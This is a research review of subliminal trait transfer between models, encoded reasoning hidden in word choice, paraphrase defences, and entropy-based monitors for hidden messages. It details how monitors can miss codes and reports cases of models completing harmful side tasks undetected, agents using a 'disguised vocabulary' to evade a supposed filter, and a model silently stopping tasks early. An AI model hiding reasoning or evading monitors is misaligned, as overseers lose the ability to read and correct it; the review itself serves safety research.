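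In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always picked its most likely token, while a preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. They suggest that the best temperature depends on how confident the teacher and student are at the tokens where they differ, but they did not test this. The result for cats does show that a trait can transfer without random sampling. The trait changes the teacher's probabilities, which can change which token is most likely.

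### Transfer between different models

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, number sequences reliably transmitted a preference only when teacher and student had the same starting parameters. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o transmitted preferences to each other, but they reportedly have the same starting parameters.

Liu and colleagues tested three open-weight models with a procedure that should have helped transfer. Before training, each student model scored 40,000 replies from a teacher. They then trained the student on the 10,000 replies with the largest gaps. The table shows how often the students named the owl after training.

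| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Malicious behaviour showed a similar pattern. A Qwen student with a Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, while no student with a different type of teacher averaged more than 1%. Many of the replies selected for a student of a different type from the teacher initially had larger gaps than those selected for a student of the same type. The signal was detectable in these students at the start, but training on it usually didn't keep moving them in the same direction.

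Tang and colleagues disagree that shared starting parameters are necessary. They trained small models thousands of times, varying one property at a time. They counted a run as a transfer if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student (Pythia unless noted) | Runs with transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
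| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The number of transfers was far above chance in every row, so transfer does not require shared starting parameters. Without them, though, it was rare and usually weak, at least with number sequences, which fits the results of Cloud and colleagues fairly well. The rare large effects still matter, since the biggest increase between Pythia models that differed in both respects was 61 points.

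Ordinary text can more readily carry a preference from one model family to another. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which teacher models answered everyday requests and a filter removed references to the thing they favoured. Follow-up studies found that the filtered text still contained subtle traces of the preference, which human readers or other models could often recognise. A student model trained on such text can learn the preference from meaning that the filter missed.

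### Is subliminal learning a side effect of low-rank training?

Most experiments with open-weight models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less memory. LoRA keeps a parameter matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two much smaller matrices, BA. Their shared dimension, the rank r, limits how many directions the change can take.

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at a middle rank, weaker at higher and lower ranks, and absent when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended heavily on context. At rank 32, a Qwen student trained and tested with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. The same student mentioned wolves in 20% of its answers when the system prompt called it ChatGPT, and in 13% when there was no system prompt. Applying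 the trained changes only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect for the animals they tested this way.

Feng and colleagues dispute this. They found that the peak at a middle rank came from using the same learning rate, or step size, for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, rank 1 transferred best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats, the rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model too, so transfer doesn't require LoRA.

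Feng and colleagues attribute the results to regularisation, meaning any constraint that pushes training towards simpler solutions, such as a low rank. Penalising large parameter changes is another such constraint, and it made high-rank students acquire the preference about as strongly as rank-8 students, or more so. More data has a similar effect because it makes each example harder to memorise. High-rank students acquired the preference less strongly from 40 passes over 10,000 sequences than from two passes over 25,800. To explain these effects, Feng and colleagues hypothesise that a liking for cats is a simple change that helps fit all the sequences at once.

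For each rank, they selected the learning rate at which the student expressed the preference most strongly, so their figures show how strong transfer can be. A developer who tunes training for another purpose may see less. Nief and colleagues found a dependence on context, which is separate from rank. A developer who tests a student with only one opening instruction could therefore miss a trait that appears with another.

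### Limiting the change during training

Liu and colleagues tested a defence that monitors the student for a specific trait. Before training, they score a fixed set of questions and answers to find which changes in the answers' probabilities indicate that trait. This gives a single number d, which is zero for the original model and rises as the student moves towards the trait. Every five training steps, the program recalculates d and adds a penalty:

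penalty = 0.05 × [max(0, d − h)² + max(0, −d − h)²]

The penalty is zero while d stays between −h and h, where h is set from the variation between questions in the original model. Inside that range, the student can learn the number task freely.

This "corridor" cut the share of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% for malicious behaviour in Qwen. Liu and colleagues compared it with a more general KL penalty, which discourages any departure from the original model's probabilities.

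| Training method | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the number task |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.55% | 99.9% |
| Corridor | 6.45% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, strength 1 | 20.06% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, strength 2 | 9.87% | 91.1% |
| KL penalty, strength 5 | 3.57% | 87.6% |

The corridor result is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 5.25 points, so the remaining risk is uncertain. Preferences for owls fell from 30.7% to 1.7% in Qwen and from 17.8% to 0.6% in Llama, but the defence also lowered Llama's accuracy on the number task by about 4 points.

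The KL results can be reconciled with the finding that regularisation strengthens transfer. Feng and colleagues mostly penalised changes in the parameters, and they searched for the penalty strength that produced the most transfer. A mild penalty can steer the student towards the simple solution while still letting it learn, whereas a strong enough penalty of any kind would stop it from learning anything, including the trait. Developers therefore can't assume that adding a penalty makes training safer.

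The corridor works only for traits that the developer has specified in advance. Filtering out divergence tokens has a similar limitation, because finding them requires comparing the teacher with others that have different preferences. EK-FAC needs no other teachers, but it needs examples of the unwanted behaviour. Weckbecker and colleagues also found that its success varied between models and animals for reasons they could not identify.

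## Do models hide reasoning in their choice of words?

A language model generates each token using everything it has written so far. It could therefore hide intermediate results in its choice of words and use them later in the same text. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) call this encoded reasoning in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. For example, a model might write a bulleted list if an intermediate result is even and a numbered list if it is odd, then use the list format to recover that information later. Someone reading its chain of thought would see nothing unusual and would miss part of the reasoning.

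Training could encourage models to hide reasoning in their choice of words. Developers reward correct answers but may also penalise some of the steps that lead to them, because those steps make the text too long or aren't what users expect. A model that hid those steps would get the reward and avoid the penalty.

### Encoded reasoning and similar behaviours

Encoded reasoning resembles several other behaviours that call for different tests.

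| Behaviour | Does the text look ordinary? | What does the unreadable or hidden part do? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | Yes | It helps the model work out its answer |
| Passing a known message | Yes | It informs another reader |
| Illegible reasoning | No | It helps the model work out its answer |
| Stated reasoning that isn't the real reasoning | Yes | The text need not contain a code at all |

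A model that passes on a known message, such as a password, already has the content and only needs to write it down. A model that reasons illegibly may use shorthand or invented words, which a reader will notice but can't follow. Terminology varies, and *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) uses "encoded reasoning" only for illegible text that isn't disguised as innocent, and calls the disguised kind "steganographic reasoning".

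A chain of thought can also be readable and still give the wrong account of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into questions for two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and found that the models sometimes used the hints without mentioning them. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) produced a similar behaviour on purpose, by training a model with prompts that gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. Rewording such reasoning shouldn't change the answer, so a test that looks for a dependence on exact wording would miss the problem.

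### Why hidden reasoning takes more than capacity

A long chain of thought has enough entropy to hide thousands of bits, so capacity is not much of an obstacle. Reasoning with the hidden bits is harder. Suppose a model has to track whether a running total is odd or even while it appears to describe the weather, with "gray" for even and "overcast" for odd. At each step, it has to find the last of these words, recall what it stood for, add the next number, choose the word for the new result and still write a sensible sentence. To pass on a message it already knows, a model only has to choose the words and write the sentences.

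Errors also carry over. If the sampler draws the wrong word, the model reads back the wrong value at the next step. If each step has a 98% chance of success, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 36%.

Schulz and colleagues found in September 2026 that models generally learn to pass hidden messages much more easily than they learn to reason in hidden text.

Encoding reasoning in its choice of words would help a model because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do one after another before it writes a token. Internal states pass from earlier tokens to later ones, but only upwards through the layers. A written token takes a result back to the first layer, where the model can build on it. Roger and Greenblatt estimate that a model with encoded reasoning could in principle do as many hidden steps as its number of layers times its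 number of tokens. For 50 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 50,000 steps instead of 50.

### A calculation hidden in an opening sentence

To show that encoded reasoning is possible, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to agree with users about politics. Each user gave a short biography that revealed their views only indirectly. For example, someone born in 1950 might say that they liked the president elected when they were 22. The model had to work out that the year was 1972 and recall that a conservative won. When it answered without intermediate steps, it matched the user's views only 54% of the time.

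The researchers then assigned a bland opening sentence to each of the 18 presidential elections from 1952 to 2020. The one for 1972 was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." They trained the model on 2,000 examples in which the answer began with the sentence for the correct year. Agreement with the user rose to 80%, although the text contained no visible reasoning about the user. Opening with a random sentence from the same list didn't help, so the improvement came from the information in the choice of sentence.

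This was a single hidden step with 18 possible values, or about 4 bits. The researchers supplied the code and trained the model to use it, but in two of six training runs the model didn't learn to use it accurately. The experiment shows that a model can use encoded reasoning, but not that ordinary training would lead to it.

### Rewording as a defence

Roger and Greenblatt also measured how much hidden information survives when another model rewords the text. An encoder hid a random message in an answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. Roger and Greenblatt wrote the encoding schemes themselves, expecting them to be at least as good as any a model would learn. The schemes included green-list watermarks adapted to carry several bits, a choice among 16 opening phrases, and made-up acronyms that spelled out the message.

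After paraphrasing, nearly every scheme carried fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. That is about 0.5% of the entropy in Llama 2's answers, which was roughly 600 bits per kilobyte. A 40-kilobyte chain of thought could still hold about 120 bits, but they would be spread so thinly that the model could hardly use them for step-by-step reasoning.

The 3-bit figure depends on several conditions. The paraphraser saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it. A separate check penalised suspicious answers, which was necessary because a paraphraser may leave in an invented acronym that it can't tell from a real one. The paraphraser also has to be too weak to read the code, or it might preserve the hidden content. Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of mathematical answers, but on general instructions it reduced the performance of both GPT-3.5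 and GPT-4 by 8%.

### Training on reworded reasoning

Paraphrasing can also test whether a model's performance depends on the exact wording of its reasoning. If it does, rewording the reasoning should lower the model's accuracy. Roger and Greenblatt cite earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, who found that 2023 models were not sensitive to exact phrasing in mathematics and logic.

Later reasoning models went through far more reinforcement learning, which gave them more opportunity to develop a code. In 2025, Roger tested an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as follows:

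1. Roger collected 10,000 of the model's scratchpads, or chains of thought, that had led to correct answers in mathematics.
2. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them. Its instructions set a standard style, and it sampled at temperature 1 so that the remaining choices of wording were partly random.
3. Roger removed the scratchpads whose length had changed by more than 25%, about one in ten, from both sets.
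4. One copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model learned to imitate the original scratchpads, and another copy learned to imitate the paraphrased ones.
5. Both copies then solved problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 1,500 answers each.

The base model had no reinforcement learning, so it should not have learned any code that such training had produced. The copy trained on the original scratchpads could learn the code from them, while the copy trained on the paraphrased ones could learn only what survived the paraphrasing. If the code was useful, the first copy should have been more accurate, but the two copies had very similar accuracy.

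The reasoning itself was necessary, since accuracy was more than 50 percentage points lower without it. Training a model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering also gave poor results, so the benefit of a scratchpad didn't come just from having more tokens to compute with.

Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. They were much less accurate overall, but whether they had learned from original or paraphrased scratchpads again made little difference. Accuracy was slightly lower when Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased the scratchpads in separate chunks. This could be a sign of encoded reasoning, but the chunks were also less consistent in style, and Roger had not filtered them by length.

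A cruder version of the test deleted words at random, which should damage a fragile code. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. The drop was about the same for original and paraphrased scratchpads. Roger considered this evidence ambiguous, since a base model has trouble learning from badly damaged text even when the text contains no code.

### How much could the test have missed?

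In the discussion of the study, one reader pointed out that a paraphraser might translate a code instead of removing it. Suppose the original model always writes an equation after a numbered list. If the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one, the new model can learn that an equation follows a bulleted list. Roger replied that paraphrasing should remove the code if it makes all lists the same or picks their format at random. The paraphrased scratchpads seemed to have a more standard style, with some random variation.

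The reader then asked how to distinguish a code that had survived from one that had never existed. Roger answered with a rough upper bound. If paraphrasing had broken at least 20% of the links between wording and later reasoning, the full contribution of encoded reasoning would be at most about five times the measured gap in accuracy. Roger put this at about 7 percentage points, which implies a measured gap of about 1.4 points:

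1.4 / 0.2 = 7 points

That is small compared with the 50 or more points the model gained from reasoning. Roger added that a gap of 5 points in a future model would be very concerning. By the same calculation, encoded reasoning could then account for 25 points.

The bound is uncertain. The 20% is a judgement from reading the paraphrased text rather than a measurement, and the calculation assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the number of broken links. A code that repeated each result several times could lose a fifth of its links without losing accuracy. Sampling noise adds to the uncertainty. If both models solved about 80% of the problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be over 4 points and the bound over 20. Roger also acknowledged that a small amount of visible reasoning might produce most of the gain, which would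 make the comparison with 50 points less reassuring.

Another objection was that training may not lead a model to hide its reasoning in mathematics unless it penalises long answers. Roger agreed that the test should be repeated with smaller limits on length, but thought the results mostly ruled out the worry that even mild pressure to be brief would produce a lot of hidden reasoning because English is an inefficient code. Another reader suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paraphraser, might share a code with its successor and preserve it. Roger thought this very unlikely but agreed that other paraphrasers were worth trying.

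The test also can't rule out that encoded reasoning helped the original model find its solutions during training. Similar accuracy shows only that the student can learn from those solutions without the code.

### Why not reword the text as the model writes it?

A more direct test would pause the model after each paragraph, replace the paragraph with a paraphrase and let the model continue from the paraphrase. If it still got the right answers, it couldn't have been relying on its original wording.

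When Roger paraphrased a model's reasoning in exploratory experiments, accuracy fell. But accuracy on MATH fell by 7% even when the model only had to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, evidently because the unfamiliar format distracted it. A drop in accuracy during paraphrasing therefore couldn't show whether the model had lost a code hidden in its choice of words or was just confused by text in an unfamiliar style.

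One proposed solution was to train the model to work with constant paraphrasing before testing it, but this might also teach it a code that survives the paraphraser. Another was to train the model on scratchpads that were divided into blocks but not paraphrased. This would get it used to the format, though the paraphrased text could still distract it.

A test for reasoning hidden in word choice should at least detect a code that is known to exist. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* checked this with a model trained to encode its reasoning by substituting words. The paper's measure of how well reasoning tolerates paraphrasing was negative for this model under every paraphrasing setting tried. This suggests that the test works for simple word-substitution codes, but a code that developed during training might be harder to disrupt.

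### Evidence from models released in 2026

Anthropic repeated Roger's experiment in April 2026 for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a document that describes the model and its safety tests. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase the scratchpads in 9,000 mathematics transcripts, then trained one copy of the base model on the original scratchpads and another on the paraphrased ones. The two copies performed very similarly on an internal mathematics test with 16 answers per question.

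Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in mathematical scratchpads. The transcripts came from an earlier version of the model, though it had already completed most of its reinforcement learning. The test covered only mathematics without tools, but hidden reasoning would probably be more dangerous in long tasks where a model acts on a computer.

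Mythos Preview also showed that a model can keep something out of its reasoning without using a code. In one evaluation, researchers told it to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that read its reasoning. It succeeded undetected in about 4% to 5% of attempts, compared with at most 3% for two earlier Claude models. When given more room to think, the earlier models mentioned the side task on nearly every attempt, but Mythos Preview wrote only about the ordinary task. Such omissions would leave no code for a paraphraser to remove.

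Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes the model's thinking text as denser than that of earlier models, full of jargon and, on rare occasions, almost completely illegible. The most extreme case came from a card puzzle used in training. The model began in plain language, but in most long attempts its text gradually turned into strings of card symbols, arrows, invented abbreviations and skull emojis. In environments where this happened, the model typically returned to more normal language just before using a tool or replying to a person.

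Nobody would mistake this text for ordinary prose, so it is illegible reasoning rather than disguised encoded reasoning. Much of it looks like shorthand for possible moves. It could still weaken the paraphrase test, because a paraphraser that can't interpret the shorthand may leave it unchanged, which would preserve any code, or garble it, which would lower accuracy even if there was no code.

Anthropic also reports one episode in which agents deliberately changed their wording. Several Mythos 5 agents had started in the same working directory by accident and kept stopping one another's programs. Some wrongly assumed that a keyword filter was scanning their thinking text, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". The episode shows agents trying to get around a monitor through their choice of words, although replacing a few suspicious words is much simpler than carrying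 out a hidden calculation.

Examining Mythos 5's activations revealed other cases where they differed from what it wrote. It sometimes stopped a task early, apparently because of fatigue or a limited token budget, without mentioning either. The activations also showed reasoning about how a grader might score its work, which it almost never wrote down. The paraphrase test would not have detected these cases because the information wasn't in the text.

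Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, ranked it among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what its thinking text contains and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Neither this system card nor the one for Mythos 5 has a section on the paraphrase test, so the direct evidence from Mythos Preview may not apply to the later models.

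Schulz and colleagues wrote that same month that nobody had yet observed disguised reasoning in a production model. This and the two paraphrase experiments make it unlikely that the models tested relied much on the wording of their reasoning when doing mathematics. There is much less evidence about other tasks.

### Information that survives rewording

A paraphraser is supposed to preserve the meaning of a text, so it also preserves information hidden in the choice of ideas. If a model can illustrate a point with any of 16 equally suitable examples, its choice can carry 4 bits. If it can make five independent points in any order, there are 120 possible orders, enough for almost 7 bits. A paraphraser that rewords every sentence but keeps the same example and order would preserve all of these bits, almost 11 in total. In a one-kilobyte answer, that would be several times the 3 bits that survived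 paraphrasing in Roger and Greenblatt's experiments.

Roger and Greenblatt call some of these cases "high entropy major choices". A paraphraser may detect that an example could contain a hidden message but be unable to generate another that works as well. Their most extreme case is a large prime number in a cryptographic program. The paraphraser can't reword it, and may not be able to produce a suitable replacement.

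One reader of Roger's 2025 study suggested that a model with a strong tendency towards an answer, but which avoids discussing it directly, could also write ordinary-looking arguments that gradually lead to it. Paraphrasing wouldn't remove this influence, because it would come from what the arguments mean. Roger agreed, but guessed that current models encode as little hidden reasoning in meaning as they do in wording. Neither experiment on Claude models tested that guess.

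Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising choices that are hard to paraphrase. For example, an evaluator could favour the standard example of a concept, require prime numbers to come from a common cryptographic library, and enforce coding rules that leave fewer arbitrary decisions. But an unusual example is sometimes the best one, and in a large program, an evaluator that understands the code less well than the model that wrote it may not know whether two function calls could be swapped.

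## Can a monitor look only at the uncertain tokens?

Detailed checks for hidden messages or hidden reasoning take a lot of compute, because a monitor may have to sample many alternatives at one position, or reword a passage and see whether the model still reaches its answer. If a sender leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a token can carry no more hidden bits on average than its entropy, so a monitor could run these checks only at the uncertain tokens.

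Wang, Yu and colleagues found that half of the tokens in the mathematical reasoning they measured had an entropy below 0.01, probably in nats. In a 500-token text, 250 such tokens could together carry less than 4 bits of a hidden message. Meteor, a method for hiding messages, hides more bits where the next token is more uncertain, and the method in *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* takes entropy into account when it ranks the candidate tokens.

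The argument is weaker for very long texts. In an AI agent's log of 100,000 tokens, the 50,000 most predictable ones could carry up to about 700 bits, enough for several 128-bit encryption keys. To use that capacity, a sender would need a method such as range coding. Range coding treats the message as one number and narrows a range around that number with each token, so the tiny amounts of information in each token can add up.

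### The cost of finding the uncertain tokens

To find the uncertain tokens, a monitor must first run a reference model over the whole text, including the predictable stretches, because each token's entropy depends on everything before it. This pass is fairly fast because the text already exists, so the model can process its tokens in parallel.

Suppose a detailed check costs 50 times as much per token as the reference pass. Checking every token then costs 50 units per token, while finding and checking the most uncertain fifth costs

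1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11 units

If the detailed check takes only twice as much compute as the reference pass, the total falls only from 2 units to 1.4. Nothing is saved if the check is the reference pass itself.

The same pass also gives the surprisal of every token in the text, so there is no reason to ignore surprisal at predictable tokens, even if the monitor runs its compute-intensive checks only at the uncertain ones.

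### Unlikely choices at predictable tokens

A sender who preserves the model's probabilities leaves no statistical trace at any token, uncertain or predictable. Cruder methods change the probabilities, and the change is easiest to detect where the model was nearly certain.

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) illustrates this with Huffman coding, an older technique that gives each candidate token a short string of bits and writes the token whose string comes next in the message. In the paper's example, the model assigns almost all the probability to "coli", which has the string 0. The next bit of an encrypted message is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the method writes "coli" only half the time.

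The table shows such a code for a choice between two tokens, where 0 stands for the likelier token and 1 for the other. The last column gives the KL divergence between the code's 50/50 output and the model's own probabilities. This is the average evidence of the code that each choice provides to an observer who knows both distributions.

| Model's probabilities | Capacity if they stay unchanged, in bits | Evidence left by the crude code, in bits |
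|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.14 | 1.84 |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 0.01 | 3.98 |

Capacity is highest at the tokens where the crude code leaves the least evidence. A monitor that checked only tokens with more than 0.9 bits of entropy would skip the last three kinds of token, where that evidence is strongest.

Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, found the same weakness in their own method. The method records how highly a model ranks each token of the secret text, then writes a new text from tokens with the same ranks. In their example, a sentence about the invasions of Britain has reached the words "Gaius Julius". Llama 3 8B gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95% there, but the method writes "Caesar" only if the corresponding token in the secret text was also ranked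 first. In a magazine article of about 1,300 tokens, the model ranked only about 40% of the tokens first.

With these figures, a position like the one after "Julius" provides at least

0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.95) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.05) = 1.65 bits

of evidence on average. Ten such positions would typically multiply the odds that the text hides something by about 90,000.

An entropy gate works better against a sender who uses a crude code only at uncertain tokens, because the predictable tokens would add only chance variation to the monitor's total, as they do for a watermark detector. At a 60/40 choice, each use of the code leaves about 0.03 bits of evidence, so 100 uses leave about 3 bits, which multiplies the odds that a code is present by about eight.

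### Surprisal minus entropy

A monitor can add up the evidence from unlikely choices by comparing each token's surprisal with the entropy at its position:

score = Σ (surprisal − entropy)

Entropy is the average surprisal, so a text sampled from the reference model should score about zero. When two tokens have probabilities of 98% and 2%, the likely one contributes −0.11 bits and the unlikely one +5.50, which average to zero if the unlikely token appears 2% of the time. If a crude code makes it appear half the time, the average contribution is +2.70 bits.

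The score grew out of work on recognising machine-written text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) makes the same comparison with the sign reversed, subtracting the average log-probability at each position from the log-probability of the token that appears there. Surprisal varies greatly from token to token, partly because some positions are harder to predict than others, and subtracting the entropy removes much of that variation. The paper attributes most of the method's improvement in accuracy to this subtraction, and a smaller part to dividing by the standard deviation.

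Small deviations need long texts because the total deviation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while random variation grows only with its square root. Suppose the score's standard deviation is 0.8 bits per token, about the figure for a 98/2 choice. The number of tokens needed to reach four standard deviations is

(4 × 0.8 / average excess surprisal)²

An average excess of 0.2 bits per token takes 256 tokens to detect, but an excess of 0.02 bits takes 25,600.

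The same arithmetic limits a sender whose method is imperfect. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, describes the square root law for messages hidden in images. Under this law, the total amount of information a sender can hide without near-certain detection grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of images, so a hundred images can safely carry only ten times as much as one. The law doesn't apply to a sender who matches the ordinary distribution exactly.

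Yan and Murawaki give a bound that works in the other direction and limits what any detector can achieve. The difference between the rates at which a test flags ordinary texts and texts with hidden messages is at most

√(0.35 × total KL divergence in bits)

Arithmetic coding, an older method that slightly distorts the probabilities, had a measured average divergence of about 0.0007 bits per token with Llama 2 7B. A 128-bit message took about 36 tokens. At that length, a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most about 9 percentage points. If the divergence per token stayed the same for 500 tokens, the limit would rise to 35 points. A practical detector may do much worse than these limits.

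The score also can't detect a message hidden in the tokens with the most room for one. At an exact 50/50 choice, either token has a surprisal of 1 bit and the entropy is 1 bit, so the choice adds zero to the score. A model could write "gray" every time, or choose between "gray" and "overcast" according to a code, without affecting the score. The same is true with more candidates if they are all equally likely.

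Missing information can distort the score in innocent text. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, tested detectors that use two reference models. These replace the entropy with the cross-entropy, which is the average surprisal the second model would assign to tokens drawn from the first:

cross-entropy = entropy of the first model + KL divergence between the two

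They compared ordinary continuations of human text with continuations written in response to an instruction that wasn't included in the detector's input. The instructed continuations had about the same surprisal but lower cross-entropy. On some datasets this was mainly because the first model became more certain, and on others because the two models agreed more. Surprisal was therefore higher relative to cross-entropy, which moved the scores of the machine-written text towards those of human writing.

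A monitor should give the reference model the same prompt and instructions as the writing model whenever possible, because otherwise an unusual but legitimate request can raise the score. Human writing also raises the score, so the score is more useful when the monitor already knows which model wrote the text than when the text's origin is unknown.

Wang, Rushing and colleagues propose a measure that also uses the predictable tokens. They plot entropy along the text and measure how far each peak rises above the valleys around it. They add up these heights, then divide by the number of tokens and by the average entropy. Machine-written text scored higher than human text, especially when the model was following an instruction. A monitor that dropped the predictable tokens couldn't compute this measure because it would lose the valleys. However, the measure detects machine authorship, and they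 did not test it on hidden messages.

### What perplexity filters miss

A simpler filter flags text with unusually high perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. This filter ignores entropy, so it can't distinguish a text on an open-ended subject from one that has odd words where the next word should have been obvious.

Norelli and Bronstein encoded secret texts as other texts and compared the results with 1,000 real Reddit posts, all cut to 85 tokens. The encoded texts were usually less probable than the secret texts, but still within the range of the real posts. A monitor with only the finished text can't compare it with the original, and a probability threshold that caught most of the encoded texts would also flag many real posts. Comparing each token's probability with the entropy at its position would make the choice after "Gaius Julius" stand out much more clearly.

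Both approaches fail when the message is hidden carefully. Yan and Murawaki's method preserves the model's probabilities, and with Llama 2 7B its texts had a median perplexity of 75.24, compared with 74.99 for ordinary sampling. They also trained classifiers to tell ordinary texts from texts with hidden messages, using pairs generated by three models. Accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Three people who judged 250 texts of each kind did no better.

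Text with low perplexity can also contain a hidden message. A hiding method that picks likely tokens too often produces fluent text with less surprisal than ordinary sampling would give. Yan and Murawaki warn against treating low perplexity as a sign that a message is well hidden, since text can read smoothly and still differ statistically from ordinary samples. A filter should therefore check for unusually low perplexity as well as unusually high perplexity.

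Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, reports more success at detecting a crude way of hiding messages. A model hid 3 bits in each sentence by rewriting it to suggest one of eight colours, for example by adding "bloodshed" for red. Shportko scored 300 such texts by the ratio of surprisal to cross-entropy. The average ratio fell from 1.65 to 1.34 after another model paraphrased the texts.

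The difference in averages was highly significant, but the score fell in only 63% of the pairs, and the standard deviations (1.23 and 0.73) were large compared with the difference. A filter based on this score would often misjudge an individual text. The comparison also didn't use clean text, because a decoder could still identify the right colour in 55% of sentences after paraphrasing, compared with 12.5% by chance.

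Shportko argues that the increase is unavoidable because hiding a message in a text without changing its meaning must make the text more complex, meaning that the shortest program that produces it gets longer. The proof assumes that either version can be reconstructed from a description of the shared meaning plus a fixed amount of extra information, but a version that hides a long, unrelated message would need more. The proof also compares an edited text with its original, but a sender can instead generate a new text, using the message in place of the sampler's random numbers. That text need not have higher surprisal than an ordinary sample. Perplexity filters are therefore useful against careless senders, but a normal perplexity is little evidence that a text hides no message.

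### Whose entropy counts?

The 50/50 blind spot matters most for encoded reasoning, where the model itself produces the code. If a model always writes "gray" when a running total is even and "overcast" when it is odd, its entropy at that word is zero, but a reference model without the code assigns each word a 50% probability. A monitor that chose tokens by the writing model's entropy would skip the word that carries the hidden result.

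The surprisal score would miss the word too. When one model writes and another scores, the average contribution of a token is

H(writing model) − H(reference model) + KL(writing model ‖ reference model)

which here is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 bits. The evidence lies in the difference between the two entropies.

If the monitor can read the writing model's probabilities, it can see this difference directly. If it can only run the model, it can restore the text up to the word in question and draw the next token again with fresh random numbers. Should a supposed 50/50 choice come out the same in all ten reruns, chance is a poor explanation, since the probability of ten matching results is

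2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.2%

This is different from fixed-seed replay, which reuses the original random numbers to check the sampler.

A text with 200 such choices would still produce about 0.4 false alarms on average, so the monitor should repeat the test on any word that fails it. Twenty reruns reduce the probability of a chance match to about 2 in a million. Weaker codes are harder to find. If the model gives the matching word a probability of only 75%, ten reruns all agree about 6% of the time, so the monitor would have to count the words over more reruns. In 40 reruns, it would see the matching word about 30 times on average, compared with 20 if the choice were fair.

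The table shows what an entropy gate would do in different cases, depending on which model's entropy it uses.

| Writing model | Reference model | Possible explanation | Checked by a gate on the writing model's entropy? | Checked by a gate on the reference model's entropy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Uncertain | A code, a habit or missing context | No | Yes |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | An ordinary choice, or a message hidden through the sampler | Yes | Yes |
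| Certain | Certain of the same token | Ordinary predictable text | No | No |
| Certain | Certain of a different token | A code, different training or missing context | No | No |

The reference model's entropy is the better basis for a gate, but it still misses cases where the two models are certain of different tokens. In those cases, the other model's token has high surprisal under the reference model, so the surprisal score would reveal it.

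Such disagreements can follow from ordinary training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found large changes at positions with a broad range of entropy. Training with one algorithm, DAPO, changed even confident predictions of the base model. Innocent disagreements are also common. At the rates that Akgül and colleagues measured, the top-ranked token would change at 10 to 41 positions in a 1,000-token text.

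### Why two models may simply differ

A model may always write "overcast" because of an ordinary bias toward that word, because its developer trained it on weather reports, or because a prompt that the monitor can't see requires the term. The ten reruns would look the same in all these cases.

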